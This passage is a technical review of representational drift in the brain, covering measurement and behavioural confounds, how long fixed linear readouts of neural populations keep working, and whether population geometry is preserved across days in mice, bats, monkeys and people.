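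Scaling makes the signal to a fixed readout stronger or weaker, but adding a behavioural signal shifts the readout's score regardless of the stimulus, unless the shift lies in the readout's null space. Sadeh and Clopath trained a linear decoder to distinguish movie frames in the first block and tested it on the second. It performed very poorly with all the neurons included, but better with only those that responded reliably to the movie. It also did better in the dataset with more viewings per block, perhaps because the extra examples helped it learn to ignore behaviour.

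Studies that measure drift by correlating whole activity vectors can find apparent drift even where there is no representation to drift. In the hippocampus, neurons had no reliable response to the movie, but the similarity between viewings still fell from one block to the next. The measure must have picked up something else, such as a change in arousal.

Behaviour may also partly explain why responses to natural movies drift more than responses to gratings. Mice ran more and had larger pupils in the second block of movies, but neither measure changed significantly between blocks of gratings. Behaviour cannot fully explain the difference, because average responses to gratings were more stable even when behaviour had changed little during both kinds of stimulus.

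All of this happened within one day, and two blocks are too few to show whether a change is gradual. Sadeh and Clopath do not rule out that changes in the brain's connections cause drift over days and weeks.

### Where people look

Eye movements can also change without affecting performance. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the gaze of 14 adults as they looked freely at pictures in six sessions over about three weeks. Some pictures appeared in every session. As these became familiar, people's gaze grew more concentrated, and the places they looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart.

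The team then dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at the least and fed the dimmed pictures into CORnet-S, an artificial network modelled on the primate visual system. The network's weights stayed fixed, but activity in all four of its main stages still became less similar between sessions as the interval between them grew.

So drift-like activity can arise in a system that does not change. But the experiment gives little reason to think gaze causes much of the drift in real brains. The number of sessions between two viewings explained only 0.12% of the variance in how much a person's gaze differed between them. The team recorded no neurons, and they rescaled the distances between network activations to run from 0 to 1, so the size of the effect cannot be compared with that of drift in an animal. Also, most of the evidence for drift comes from mice, which lack a fovea,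 the small area of sharp vision that people direct at what they are looking at.

### Bats on repeated flights

Liberti and colleagues' study of bats provides the best example of a code that looks stable once researchers account for behaviour. The team filmed 562 CA1 neurons in seven Egyptian fruit bats as they flew around a room about 5.6 metres long to collect fruit from feeders. Ceiling cameras tracked the bats' position to the millimetre. Each bat developed its own set of routes, and 73% of the 4,731 flights followed a route the bat used repeatedly. About 88% of the neurons were tuned to a stage of at least one of these repeated routes.

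Because the bats repeated their flights precisely, the team could compare a neuron's activity on the same route on different days. The average correlation fell by only 0.02 per day, and even this small decline may reflect changes in the bats' flights rather than drift, since flights along the same route also became slightly less alike over the days. When a neuron was active on several routes, its activity varied more on the routes that the bat flew less consistently. The team also simulated neurons whose firing fields never moved and calculated how they would have appeared given the bats' actual flights. These neurons showed a similar decline.

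In another experiment, with two bats, the team switched the lights off for 20 minutes in the middle of each session. When they mapped where each neuron fired in the room, the maps seemed to change in the dark, as other researchers had found. But the bats also chose different routes in the dark. On routes they flew in both conditions, the neurons' tuning changed no more between light and dark than it did within either condition.

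Many researchers who study rodents average a neuron's activity over every visit to a place, even though the animal may arrive at a different speed or from a different direction. Liberti and colleagues predict that other species will also show a stable code if researchers compare only closely matched movements. But they consider it possible that mice have a less stable hippocampal code, so behaviour may not explain all the drift in mice. Their procedures also favoured stability to some extent, because they used only neighbouring sessions in which the image had stayed steady and only cells they could identify clearly in at least two sessions. Moreover, the mice in the 2013 recordings ran back and forth on a short track, which left them little choice of route.

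### A controlled virtual environment

Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025) tested the behavioural explanation in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* by keeping mice's surroundings and behaviour as constant as they could. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* describes the design. The mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by screens, through a virtual maze that was identical in every session. A cone over the nose delivered the same scent each time, and white noise kept the background sound constant. The team filmed hippocampal neurons through a window in the skull and compared runs at the same speed.

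These controls did not reduce the drift, although Daniel Dombeck, the senior author, told Live Science that he had been sure they would. Differences in the sensory environment or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Only about 5–10% of the recorded cells responded consistently in every session.

The best predictor of a cell's drift over the following days was its excitability, or how readily it fires, with more excitable cells drifting less. Changes in the surroundings or in running speed alone would not obviously explain this pattern. Some of the link could come from the measurement, because a cell that fires more gives a clearer signal and a more precise estimate of its tuning. In the 2013 recordings, however, a cell's activity level did not predict whether it would be a place cell again.

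Climer and colleagues cannot rule out a small effect of behaviour, and a mouse may be more alert on one run than on another at the same speed. But if changes in running speed, smell or sound caused most of the drift, the controls should have slowed it considerably. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mice than the comparison with bats, which involves both a different species and a different task. The experiment does not explain why the bats' code was so much more stable.

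### Elapsed time and experience

In most experiments, the number of days elapsed and the animal's time in the environment increase together. Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023), in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, separated them by letting mice explore two familiar environments, one every two days and the other every four. Over eight days, a mouse gains twice as much experience of one environment as of the other, while the same number of visits takes twice as long in the less visited one.

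The passage of time changed how active the cells were, while experience changed where they fired. The changes in spatial tuning were specific to one environment and largely independent of the changes in activity.

*Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus* (Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect of experience within a single day. Mice ran on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. The longer they spent on a track, the more their place cells' responses to it changed, regardless of how much time had passed between visits. With experience, the number of place cells fell and their activity carried more information about location. Some of this change would therefore not count as drift under Micou and O'Leary's narrower definition, which excludes changes that make a code more precise or economical.

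A slow loss of focus or a fading indicator could also make cells seem less active over time, but would not easily explain why a cell's tuning changes in one environment and not in another, since both measurements come from the same cells. Changes that depend on experience are harder to separate from changes in behaviour. Lee and Brandon (2023) point out in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1* that an active animal inevitably varies its behaviour. Both teams tested several kinds of behavioural variation and found that these did not explain the effect of experience, but no experiment can give an animal more active experience without also making its behaviour more varied.

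Experience does not drive changes in tuning in every brain area. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of trained mice on pairs of days a week apart. Between recordings, the mice either practised the task daily or had no contact with it. Their neurons' tuning changed by the same small amount in both cases, and decoders trained on the first day worked equally well on the second. Drift in this area seems to depend on elapsed time.

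### How much could each objection explain?

No study has worked out how much of the drift in a single set of recordings comes from measurement, how much from behaviour and how much from the brain itself, but some results allow rough estimates.

Driscoll and colleagues' parietal recordings put an upper limit on how many neurons were falsely matched across days. Neurons reversed their preference between left and right turns only about a tenth as often as they would have if cells had been paired at random. Even if false matches caused every reversal, they would make up only about a tenth of the pairs with a clear preference on both days, which is too few to explain why most neurons lost or changed their relationship to the task within about 20 days.

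Missing cells could matter more. In the bat recordings, the team lost track of about 2% of the cells per day even when the image was steady. If a recording in mice lost cells at that rate and never found them again, about 10% would be missing after 5 days and 45% after 30. In the 2013 recordings, the share of place cells that had a field again fell from 25% to 15% between those days. Such losses would be enough to produce that whole decline, but would explain little of the initial drop to 25%. The two teams used different animals and software, so missing cells may not have caused the decline. Still, turnover is weak evidence of slow drift if researchers count a missing cell as one that has changed. Comparisons that use only cells found on both days avoid this problem.

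The share of drift due to behaviour seems to depend on the timescale and the animal. In the mouse visual cortex, behaviour may explain most of the change over an hour or two, since mice that behaved steadily showed little drift, though Sadeh and Clopath give no percentage. In bats, small differences between flights might account for the entire decline of 0.02 per day. Behaviour may similarly explain the drift in Jensen and colleagues' rats, because changes in their neural activity followed changes in their movements about as closely as in simulated neurons with fixed tuning. In the mouse hippocampus, where drift over several days is much larger, Climer and colleagues could not detect any contribution from behaviour.

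## Can a fixed linear readout keep working while the neurons change?

In mice, much drift remains after researchers allow for tracking errors and changes in behaviour. Whether it ruins a fixed readout depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If activity changes at random, a readout from a large population can last a long time, but it will eventually fail. In recordings from the parietal cortex, readouts of a mouse's position get worse within two weeks, but in the hippocampus researchers could still identify the shape of a mouse's enclosure after almost three weeks.

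### Which changes affect the score

Suppose the activity vector for some stimulus changes from x to x + D. The readout's score was w·x + b and is now w·(x + D) + b, so

change in score = w·D = |w| |D| cos φ

Here |w| and |D| are the lengths of the two vectors and φ is the angle between them. Only the part of D along w changes the score, and the rest lies in the null space.

A readout with several outputs has a smaller null space than one with a single output. *Constraints on neural redundancy* calls activity patterns redundant if they produce the same downstream readout. *Advancing brain-machine interfaces*, which discusses devices controlled by neural activity, gives the number of directions in which such patterns can differ. If n neurons drive d independent outputs, n − d directions have no effect on any output.

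When a readout separates two conditions, the difference between their drifts also matters. If activity changes by D₁ before left turns and by D₂ before right turns, the gap between the scores changes by w·(D₁ − D₂). Drift that both conditions share doesn't change the gap, but it can still cause errors. In the four-neuron example, left and right turns scored 2 and −2 on day 1. If shared drift adds 3 to both, they score 5 and 1. The gap is still 4 and the AUC is the same, but the readout now classifies every trial as a left turn. Changing the offset b would correct this without changing the weights.

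### Random drift in many dimensions

If a change D is equally likely to point in any direction in the activity space of N neurons, on average 1/N of its squared length lies along w. This is because the space can be described by N perpendicular axes, with one along w. The squared lengths of D along these axes add up to the squared length of D, and each axis gets an equal share on average. With 100 neurons, an average of 1% of the squared length lies along w, so the typical change along w is a tenth of the length of D. With 10,000 neurons, it is a hundredth.

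Adding neurons increases the signal but does not make the score drift less. If each neuron's activity changes independently by a typical amount s per day, the squared length of D averages Ns², and a 1/N share of that is s² for any N. If two conditions differ by δ in every neuron, their activity vectors are δ√N apart, and a readout of length 1 along the coding direction picks up that whole distance. Its score still drifts by only about s per day, because the signals add up in the weighted sum while the independent changes partly cancel.

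Random drift accumulates, however. After T days of independent steps, the typical change along w is s√T, which equals the original gap when

T = N(δ/s)²

Suppose a neuron's typical daily change is twice as large as the difference it signals. The accumulated drift in the readout then matches the gap after 25 days with 100 neurons and after 250 days with 1,000. A fixed readout lasts longer in proportion to the population's size, but not indefinitely.

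Real neurons cannot drift without limit, because their firing rates cannot fall below zero or exceed some maximum. Instead, the coding direction gradually becomes unrelated to the original one. By the same 1/N argument, two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the old readout retains only about 1/√N of the gap, with a random sign. High dimensionality therefore limits the damage early on but makes the later loss nearly complete. Micou and O'Leary likewise expect independent, accumulating changes to eventually reduce a fixed readout to chance.

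But neural activity does not vary equally in all directions. In experiments with brain-computer interfaces, researchers choose the readout weights themselves, so they know which changes in activity leave the output unaffected (the null space). *Constraints on neural redundancy* reports that activity recorded under one set of weights predicted well how activity would be distributed in the null space of another. If drift also favours certain directions, a readout could last much longer or fail much sooner than it would if drift were random.

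### When the coding direction turns

The damage can also be described by the angle by which the coding direction has turned. Tsatsos derives a simple rule for the loss this rotation causes, as a reference point for tests on language models.

Suppose that the activity vectors from repeated trials form two round Gaussian clouds, one for each condition, with the same spread σ in every direction. Their centres are a distance d'σ apart, so d' measures the separation in units of the noise. The readout has length 1 and points from one centre to the other. Later, the line between the centres has turned by an angle θ, but the distance is the same. Measured along w, the centres are now only d'σ cos θ apart. The spread along w is still σ, because the clouds are round. The readout therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

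new separation = d' cos θ

To convert this into an AUC, pick one trial at random from each condition and subtract one score from the other. The two scores vary independently, so their variances add, and the difference has a mean of d'σ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d' of 2.09. If the coding direction turns by 30°, the readout keeps 0.87 of that, or 1.81, and the AUC falls to about 0.90.

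| Turn in the coding direction | Share of separation kept | AUC of the old readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

The first 30° of drift reduce performance very little and the last 30° reduce it the most, so a readout that has barely declined in a short experiment may still fail later. The rule also assumes that the clouds are round. Real activity varies far more in some directions than in others, so the old readout will do better than predicted if the later noise along w is small, and worse if it is large.

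Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, found that a fixed linear readout kept working across sessions, even though readouts trained on different sessions appeared to differ greatly. They used public recordings from the primary visual cortex of 73 mice that watched a 30-second movie ten times in each of three sessions, one to nine days apart. Between sessions, the average response vector for a given second of the movie drifted by slightly more than its own length. For each session, they trained a linear classifier to tell the first second of the movie from the last. The angle between the weight vectors of classifiers from different sessions averaged 57°, but a classifier trained on one session lost little accuracy when tested on another.

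When the team instead rotated the classifiers by the same angle in random directions, the classifiers performed only slightly worse. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from the number of dimensions and does not depend on the drift occurring in directions that leave the readout unaffected.

By the cosine rule, a turn of 57° should reduce an AUC of 0.93 to 0.79. One likely reason for the mismatch is that 57° is the angle between two fitted sets of weights, which can differ even if the coding direction has not moved. Each classifier learned from only about ten examples per class, too few to determine its weights precisely.

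In an artificial network, researchers can inspect the actual readout and see how misleading such angles can be. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to classify images, then continued training while randomly switching off units, which made the activity of the second-to-last layer drift. Classifiers the team fitted to this layer at different times differed by 71°, but the network's own output weights turned by only 2.6° over five passes through the data. The drift was almost perpendicular to these weights, though no more so than a random direction would be.

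The team also analysed mice that had to lick when a picture changed. Activity on successful and missed trials drifted in partly similar directions, 57° to 69° apart on average, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. Drift shared by both kinds of trial does not reduce the gap between the two scores. However, the measured drift hardly grew with the number of days over these intervals, so the recordings are a weak test of what happens to a readout over months.

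### Reading position from the parietal cortex

Rule and colleagues used readouts to estimate a mouse's position, speed and heading at each moment as it ran through the virtual maze, a more demanding task than separating two classes. To compare days, they used only neurons they could identify in every session. This left 101 to 146 neurons in each of four mice, with 7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days.

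A readout fitted on one day made larger errors on more distant days. Choosing the best neurons would not have solved this, because the best choice kept changing. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the variables well on a single day, but at most 1% of the cells ranked in the top tenth on every day. Even a cell that kept its preferred location could become noisier, which made its old weight too large. Of the quarter of cells with the most stable preferred locations, no more than 8% stayed in the top quarter for signal-to-noise ratio.

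A single readout fitted jointly to all the days did much better, with errors only slightly larger than those of daily readouts. To test whether random drift would have allowed this, the team built a simulation from each mouse's real activity on the first day. They used a random set of weights to generate an artificial "position" from that activity, then changed the weights at random from one simulated day to the next. They adjusted the noise and the rate of change until one-day readouts were as accurate, and lost accuracy as fast, as in the real data. In this simulation, joint readouts lost accuracy faster than they did in the mice.

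The simulation came closer to the real data when the team restricted the random changes to a small set of directions. In three of the four mice, it matched the data with 14 to 26 dimensions of drift, about a fifth of the total. Drift limited in this way leaves many directions in which a lasting readout could lie.

Rule and colleagues conclude that the drift is partly systematic, and suggest that the need to keep the code consistent constrains it. The comparison does not settle this, because their simulation assumed one kind of random drift, in which all the weights change a little every day. Micou and O'Leary later found that some neurons in the same recordings switched abruptly from one stable preferred location to another. If only some neurons switch within two weeks, a joint readout could rely on the rest, even if nothing in the brain coordinates the changes.

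The team also measured the direction of the drift. On their scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the drift lies entirely along the strongest direction of a given kind. The drift's overlap with the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze was 0.11 to 0.24, while random drift would rarely have exceeded 0.06 to 0.10. Its overlap with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial at the same place was larger, at 0.29 to 0.43.

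Most of the drift does not follow the coding directions, but more of it does than chance would produce. The drift's strong overlap with noise may limit the readout error, since a well-fitted readout already gives little weight to directions in which activity fluctuates a lot. But because the drift also overlaps with the coding directions, w·D is not zero, and a fixed readout of these neurons will eventually fail.

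That conclusion applies to the recorded neurons, which are a small part of the population. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) simulated networks whose activity drifts while a fixed linear readout keeps giving exactly the right output. Such a readout was hard to detect from only some of the neurons. In case A of the four-neuron example, the readout (1, 1, −1, −1) keeps its gap of 4 because neurons 2 and 4 take over from neurons 1 and 3. A researcher who recorded only neurons 1 and 3 would see the gap fall from 4 to 0. The parietal data therefore cannot rule out a lasting readout that uses many more cells.

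### How much would the weights have to change?

If a fixed readout fails slowly, small corrections might be enough to keep it accurate. Rule and colleagues estimated the size of these corrections by fitting a separate set of weights for each day while penalising changes between sessions. They minimised

(1 − λ) × (squared error over all days) + λ × (squared change in weights between sessions)

With λ = 0, each day gets its own best readout, and as λ approaches 1, the weights become the same on every day. Between these extremes, changing the weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to come close to the accuracy of daily readouts. This calculation uses data from all days at once, including days an animal would not yet have experienced, so it doesn't show how a brain could find these weights.

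The team therefore tested a simple learning rule, least mean squares, which adjusts the weights after each observation:

error = target − (w·x + b)

new w = w + η × error × x

The learning rate η sets the step size. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to its own neuron's activity, so a synapse would need no information about the other synapses.

In case B of the four-neuron example, the old readout (1, 1, −1, −1) gives a score of 0 for both turns. The targets are the day-1 scores, 2 for left and −2 for right, with η = 0.05 and b fixed at 0. On a left turn, activity is (2, 2, 3, 1) and the error is 2, so the weights become (1.2, 1.2, −0.7, −0.9). On the next trial, a right turn, activity is (2, 2, 1, 3), the score is 1.4 and the error is −3.4, so the weights become (0.86, 0.86, −0.87, −1.41). After one trial of each kind, the gap between the left and right scores has grown from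 0 to 1.08, and further trials bring it towards 4.

In the real recordings, the rule compensated for the drift by changing the weights by about 10% per day. In one mouse with 144 usable neurons, the team fitted the starting weights to the first two sessions and then applied the rule. The position error stayed within 3% of the joint readout's error, while the starting weights performed worse and worse without updates. With the simulated random drift, reaching the same accuracy required weight changes of 93% per day. When the team limited the changes to 10% per day, the readout performed worse than chance.

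Each synapse would probably need to change less in a brain, because a cortical neuron typically receives at least ten times as many inputs as this readout had. When the team pooled 1,238 cells from different mice into one artificial population, the required change levelled off at less than 4% per day.

The main gap in this account is the source of the error signal. The rule used the mouse's true position at every moment, but a downstream neuron would need other feedback or a way to adapt without an error signal. The result makes it plausible that modest plasticity could compensate for drift, but it is not evidence that the mouse's brain does this.

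### Reading context from the hippocampus

Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*. They imaged CA1 in five mice for 32 days, tracking 4,070 cells in total. Each mouse spent 20 minutes a day exploring an enclosure in one of six shapes. Two shapes were familiar, and four were intermediate between them. "Context" here means the shape of the enclosure.

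For every pair of sessions, the team compared each cell's map of activity across the enclosure and averaged the similarity over cells. They plotted the sessions as points on a plane, with less similar sessions further apart. One direction separated the two familiar shapes, and another separated early sessions from late ones. In all five mice, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, at angles between 85° and 100°.

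Drift also took nearly the same direction in both familiar shapes, differing by only 4° to 24°. In the team's simulations, this pattern appeared when drift built up over time regardless of the shape, but not when each shape or group of shapes drifted separately. If the drift D is the same for every context, it shifts all their scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If D is also perpendicular to w, the scores do not change and the threshold needs no correction.

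The right angles on the plane suggest this but do not establish it. The method preserves only the order of the distances between sessions, so an angle on the plane need not equal the angle between the corresponding activity vectors.

A second analysis directly tested whether population activity could be used to predict a session's shape. The team took six consecutive days, one for each shape, as a reference set. For each session outside that set, they found the reference session with the most similar population activity and predicted that the shapes were the same. Accuracy remained high, with no significant decline, even when the two sessions were 19 or more days apart, although the similarity to the best match continued to fall. If drift reduces all six similarities by about the same amount, the same reference session remains the best match.

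Keinath and colleagues infer that a downstream readout set up once would keep working for weeks without adjustment. But their test was easier than such a readout's task. It compared maps built from 20 minutes of exploration, whereas a downstream neuron has to respond to activity as it arrives. It also chose the best of six matches, which cancels changes shared by all six. Comparing a single score with a fixed threshold would not cancel them. Learning may also have helped, because the maps of the two familiar shapes differed more at the end of the experiment than at the start.

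Some cells would have been particularly useful to a lasting readout. Cells whose activity changed in an orderly way with the enclosure's shape during one six-day sequence tended to have more stable maps in the other sequences, even when the groups compared had similar firing rates. In the parietal cortex, by contrast, Rule and colleagues found that a cell's past reliability did not guarantee later reliability.

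### Why the two results differ

The length of the experiments does not explain the difference. Readouts got worse with time in parietal recordings that lasted at most 15 days, while context was still readable in the hippocampus after 19 days or more. Brain area does not obviously explain it either. In their review, van der Veldt and colleagues rank drift as fastest in the hippocampus and also pronounced in association areas such as the parietal cortex, so reading out context from the hippocampus should have been at least as difficult.

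The number of values that a readout must distinguish probably matters more. Suppose a score has to separate two values, with a threshold halfway between them. The score can shift by almost half its range before it causes errors. With ten evenly spaced values, a shift of one eighteenth of the range is enough. When the readout estimates a continuous quantity such as position, any drift along w adds directly to the error. Aitken and colleagues similarly note that the fixed readouts in the piriform cortex, which failed within a month, had to separate more classes and used fewer cells than those in the visual cortex.

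Rule and colleagues also used much less activity for each estimate, decoding position from individual frames at about five per second, while Keinath and colleagues used a whole session. Averaging over more activity reduces noise and increases d', so a readout can remain accurate through more drift. If d' starts at 10, a 60° turn in the coding direction halves it to 5, and the AUC is still above 0.999. The same turn reduces the AUC from 0.93 to 0.77 when d' starts at 2.09.

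Finally, some variables may have more durable codes than others. Franco and Goard provide the best evidence. In the same retrosplenial neurons, over the same five days, fixed classifiers lost accuracy faster for the mouse's choice than for the maze. Both variables also had two values, so the brain area, the interval and the number of values cannot explain the difference.

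## Does the population keep its geometry when its neurons change?

A fixed readout can fail even when the relationships between activity patterns stay exactly the same. Suppose two neurons respond to three odours, and their responses change over a few weeks as follows:

| Odour | Day 1 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (4, 4) |
| B | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| C | (2, 5) | (1, 2) |

On day 1, A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are about 3.6 apart. The later distances are the same because the triangle they form has only rotated by 90° and shifted. But the readout w = (1, 0), which gave A a score of 4 and B a score of 2 on day 1, now gives both a score of 4.

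The geometry of a population code is the set of distances and angles between its activity patterns. Rotations preserve it because a rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. With activity vectors x and y written as rows,

|xR − yR|² = (x − y)RRᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = |x − y|²

Rotations preserve dot products, (wR)·(xR) = w·x, so rotating a readout's weights along with the activity restores its original scores. The same rotation corrects every linear readout of the population, whereas each readout would need its own correction if the patterns had moved independently. A shift, which is roughly what Keinath and colleagues found in the hippocampus, is even easier to correct because only the offset b has to change.

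A rotation in this sense does not require coordinated changes among neurons. In case B of the four-neuron example, some neurons took over the roles of others. Any such exchange is a rotation or a reflection, both of which preserve distances, so every neuron in a population could change its tuning without altering the geometry.

### Three ways to compare two days

Researchers can compare the geometry on two days without matching neurons. *NeuroLens* (2026) describes how to do this with representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. For each day, researchers build a matrix of how much the activity differs between every pair of conditions, such as two odours or two positions. The correlation between the two matrices measures how similar the geometries are. Noise alone makes the matrices differ somewhat, so *NeuroLens* corrects the difference between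 days for the change within a day.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation itself. Let X and Y contain the activity on two days, with one row per condition and one column per neuron. The method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Procrustes distance is what remains at this minimum, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) explains. It ignores rotations and reflections, but *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that it still registers a change in the overall scale of activity. The distance also has a meaning for readouts. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised codes limits how much linear readouts fitted to each can differ on average,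 although a particular readout may differ by more.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive than Procrustes analysis. It fits a separate linear map to each day's activity, choosing the two maps that make the resulting signals correlate as strongly as possible. These maps can stretch and shear the activity as well as rotate it, which is why *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) calls the method affine-invariant. If neuron 1 in the odour example doubled its later activity, Procrustes analysis would show a mismatch, but CCA would still give a perfect match. A high canonical correlation therefore shows that a linear map connects the two codes, but the distances within them may still have changed.

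Both kinds of map can make a code look more stable than it is, because they have many free parameters. A rotation of 100 neurons has 4,950 free parameters (100 × 99/2). With ten signals per day and only ten time points, CCA could match any two recordings perfectly. The best safeguard is to fit the map on some conditions and test it on others. If the geometry has persisted, a rotation learned from half the positions in a maze should predict the activity at the other half.

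### Monkeys reaching for up to two years

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) reports the longest test of this kind. Six monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of several targets, usually eight. Implanted electrodes recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex (which helps plan movements) or a part of the somatosensory cortex that receives feedback from the skin and muscles. The recordings spanned about 20 days to about two years, depending on the monkey. The monkeys' movements stayed similar, with correlations between hand velocities on different days averaging more than 0.77.

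Activity on the electrodes changed greatly within about two weeks, but much of this was because the electrodes picked up different neurons. The experiment therefore tests whether different samples of neurons reveal the same population activity over time, rather than whether the same neurons drift.

The team first used principal component analysis to summarise each day's recording with a few signals, ten for the motor cortex, that captured most of the variation the neurons shared. They then selected equal numbers of reaches to each target and put them in the same order, so that every time point on one day had a counterpart on the other. CCA rescaled each day's signals to have equal variance and no correlation with one another, then rotated the two sets to match. This gave the team a map that converted the later day's signals into the first day's coordinates.

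In one monkey's motor cortex, the four best-matching signals after alignment were 93% as similar across days as between two sets of trials from the same day. Without alignment, the figure was 38%. A linear decoder trained to estimate hand velocity on one day was also tested on another day's activity. With aligned signals, it did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same day, even up to two years later. A decoder applied to the recorded activity without alignment did much worse.

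In an example from the premotor cortex, a classifier had to identify the target before the monkey moved. It was right 73% of the time when trained and tested on the same day. When it was tested on a different day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment and 23% without it. Chance was 12.5%.

The decoder's weights stayed fixed, but it worked only because the researchers corrected its input for each new day. They used the targets to pair the reaches, but did not use hand velocity to find the correction. The results show that a linear map can recover a stable structure, but not that a readout would work for two years without these corrections.

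Gallego and colleagues tested whether CCA could make unstable activity look stable. Alignment was clearly worse when they distorted the signals with a nonlinear transformation, and it was also worse for simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of the hand. CCA therefore does not match just any two sets of signals from the same task. But they acknowledge that CCA would also remove any linear change in the brain's own activity, so it can't distinguish between a stable code recorded through different neurons and one that has rotated. A stable code is plausible, since Jensen and colleagues found that single neurons in the motor cortex of rats kept their tuning for weeks.

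A good match is weak evidence that one brain has preserved its code. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used the same procedure to align the motor cortex activity of different monkeys making the same reaches. The monkeys had no neurons in common and no shared history, yet their signals matched after alignment. Similar movements and similarly organised brains may be enough to produce a match, even if neither brain actively keeps its code constant.

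### Mouse cortex over 47 days

Peters and colleagues recorded more than 110,000 neurons and could follow many of them from one session to another. The mice walked through a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that carried the microscope and kept them on a set path. The team recorded from the retrosplenial, visual, somatosensory and motor cortex in 13 or 14 sessions. They divided the maze into 36 positions and calculated the average activity vector at each.

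The activity at a given position changed greatly. Its correlation fell from 0.47 between neighbouring sessions to 0.12 between the most distant ones, and an exponential fit suggested it would eventually fall close to zero. But the matrices of similarities between positions hardly changed. Their correlation was 0.973 between neighbouring sessions and 0.939 between the most distant, compared with an average of 0.21 when the team randomly relabelled the positions.

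Procrustes analysis gave a similar result. The correlation between the activity vectors of two sessions averaged 0.334 before alignment and 0.979 after it. However, aligning shuffled data produced a correlation of 0.497, higher than that of the real data before alignment, so part of the improvement comes from the flexibility of the map. The team also fitted and scored each rotation on the same 36 average vectors, so the result does not show that the rotation would work for other positions or other activity.

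The similarity matrices could be stable even if nothing coordinated the drift. If every neuron received a new, random place field in each session, the matrix would stay almost the same. With thousands of neurons, the similarity between two positions would depend on their distance apart and the typical field width, not on which neuron has which field. Relabelling the positions is too easy a comparison, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring positions that almost any code for a maze would have. Simulated neurons with randomly reassigned fields would be a better test.

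All four regions changed at about the same rate, with time constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions, or roughly a month. The similarity between some pairs of sessions was higher or lower than the general decline predicted, and these deviations tended to occur in all four regions at once. Their correlation between regions averaged 0.66, and was still 0.49 after the team allowed for measured behaviour and left out the first three sessions.

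This comparison measures only how much each region changed, so it gives evidence that the amounts of drift are linked, but none that the rotations are. Two regions could change by the same amount in every session while rotating in unrelated ways. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that a signal common to the whole session, such as image quality or the general state of the cortex, could produce the correlation. Another possible cause is that the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, which could have altered activity in all four regions together.

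### Hippocampus and human visual cortex

The conference abstract *Representational drift in hippocampal CA1 is geometrically preserved* (Sylte et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in the hippocampus. The tuning of individual CA1 neurons drifted, but the population's activity shifted and rotated without changing its internal geometry. Reversing the shift and rotation made it possible to recover the cells' spatial tuning on later days. The abstract doesn't report how many animals, cells or days were studied, or measure how well the correction worked, so it adds only limited support.

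In people, drift looks more like a shift in average activity. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes over about a year. The scans measured blood flow in small cubes of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. Roth and Merriam fitted a model of each cube's responses in every session, and its predictions were worse for more distant sessions. This decline disappeared when they subtracted each cube's average response. Some cubes had become more active overall and others less, regardless of the picture.

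The similarities between responses to different pictures did not change measurably over the year. But people saw different pictures in each session, so Roth and Merriam had to compare responses simulated from the fitted models. Each of their measurements also averages over so many cells that single neurons could have changed their tuning without affecting it.

### Recordings in which the geometry changes

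The piriform cortex provides the clearest evidence against preserved geometry. Schoonover and colleagues calculated the correlations between responses to different odours on each recording day, then compared each pair of days by computing ‖A − B‖, where A and B are the two days' correlation matrices. The difference grew with the time between the two days and approached the level they found after shuffling the odour labels. Two odours that evoked similar activity at first might therefore evoke quite different activity a month later. If so, no single rotation could restore the old readouts. The analysis does not depend on following individual neurons, so tracking errors cannot easily explain the result.

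Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, reached the same conclusion by measuring angles. With eight odours, each forms 21 angles with pairs of the others. These angles changed more and more over 32 days, both in Schoonover and colleagues' data and in a simulated olfactory cortex whose synapses fluctuated at random. But the odours remained distinguishable throughout, so a readout refitted each day could still identify them.

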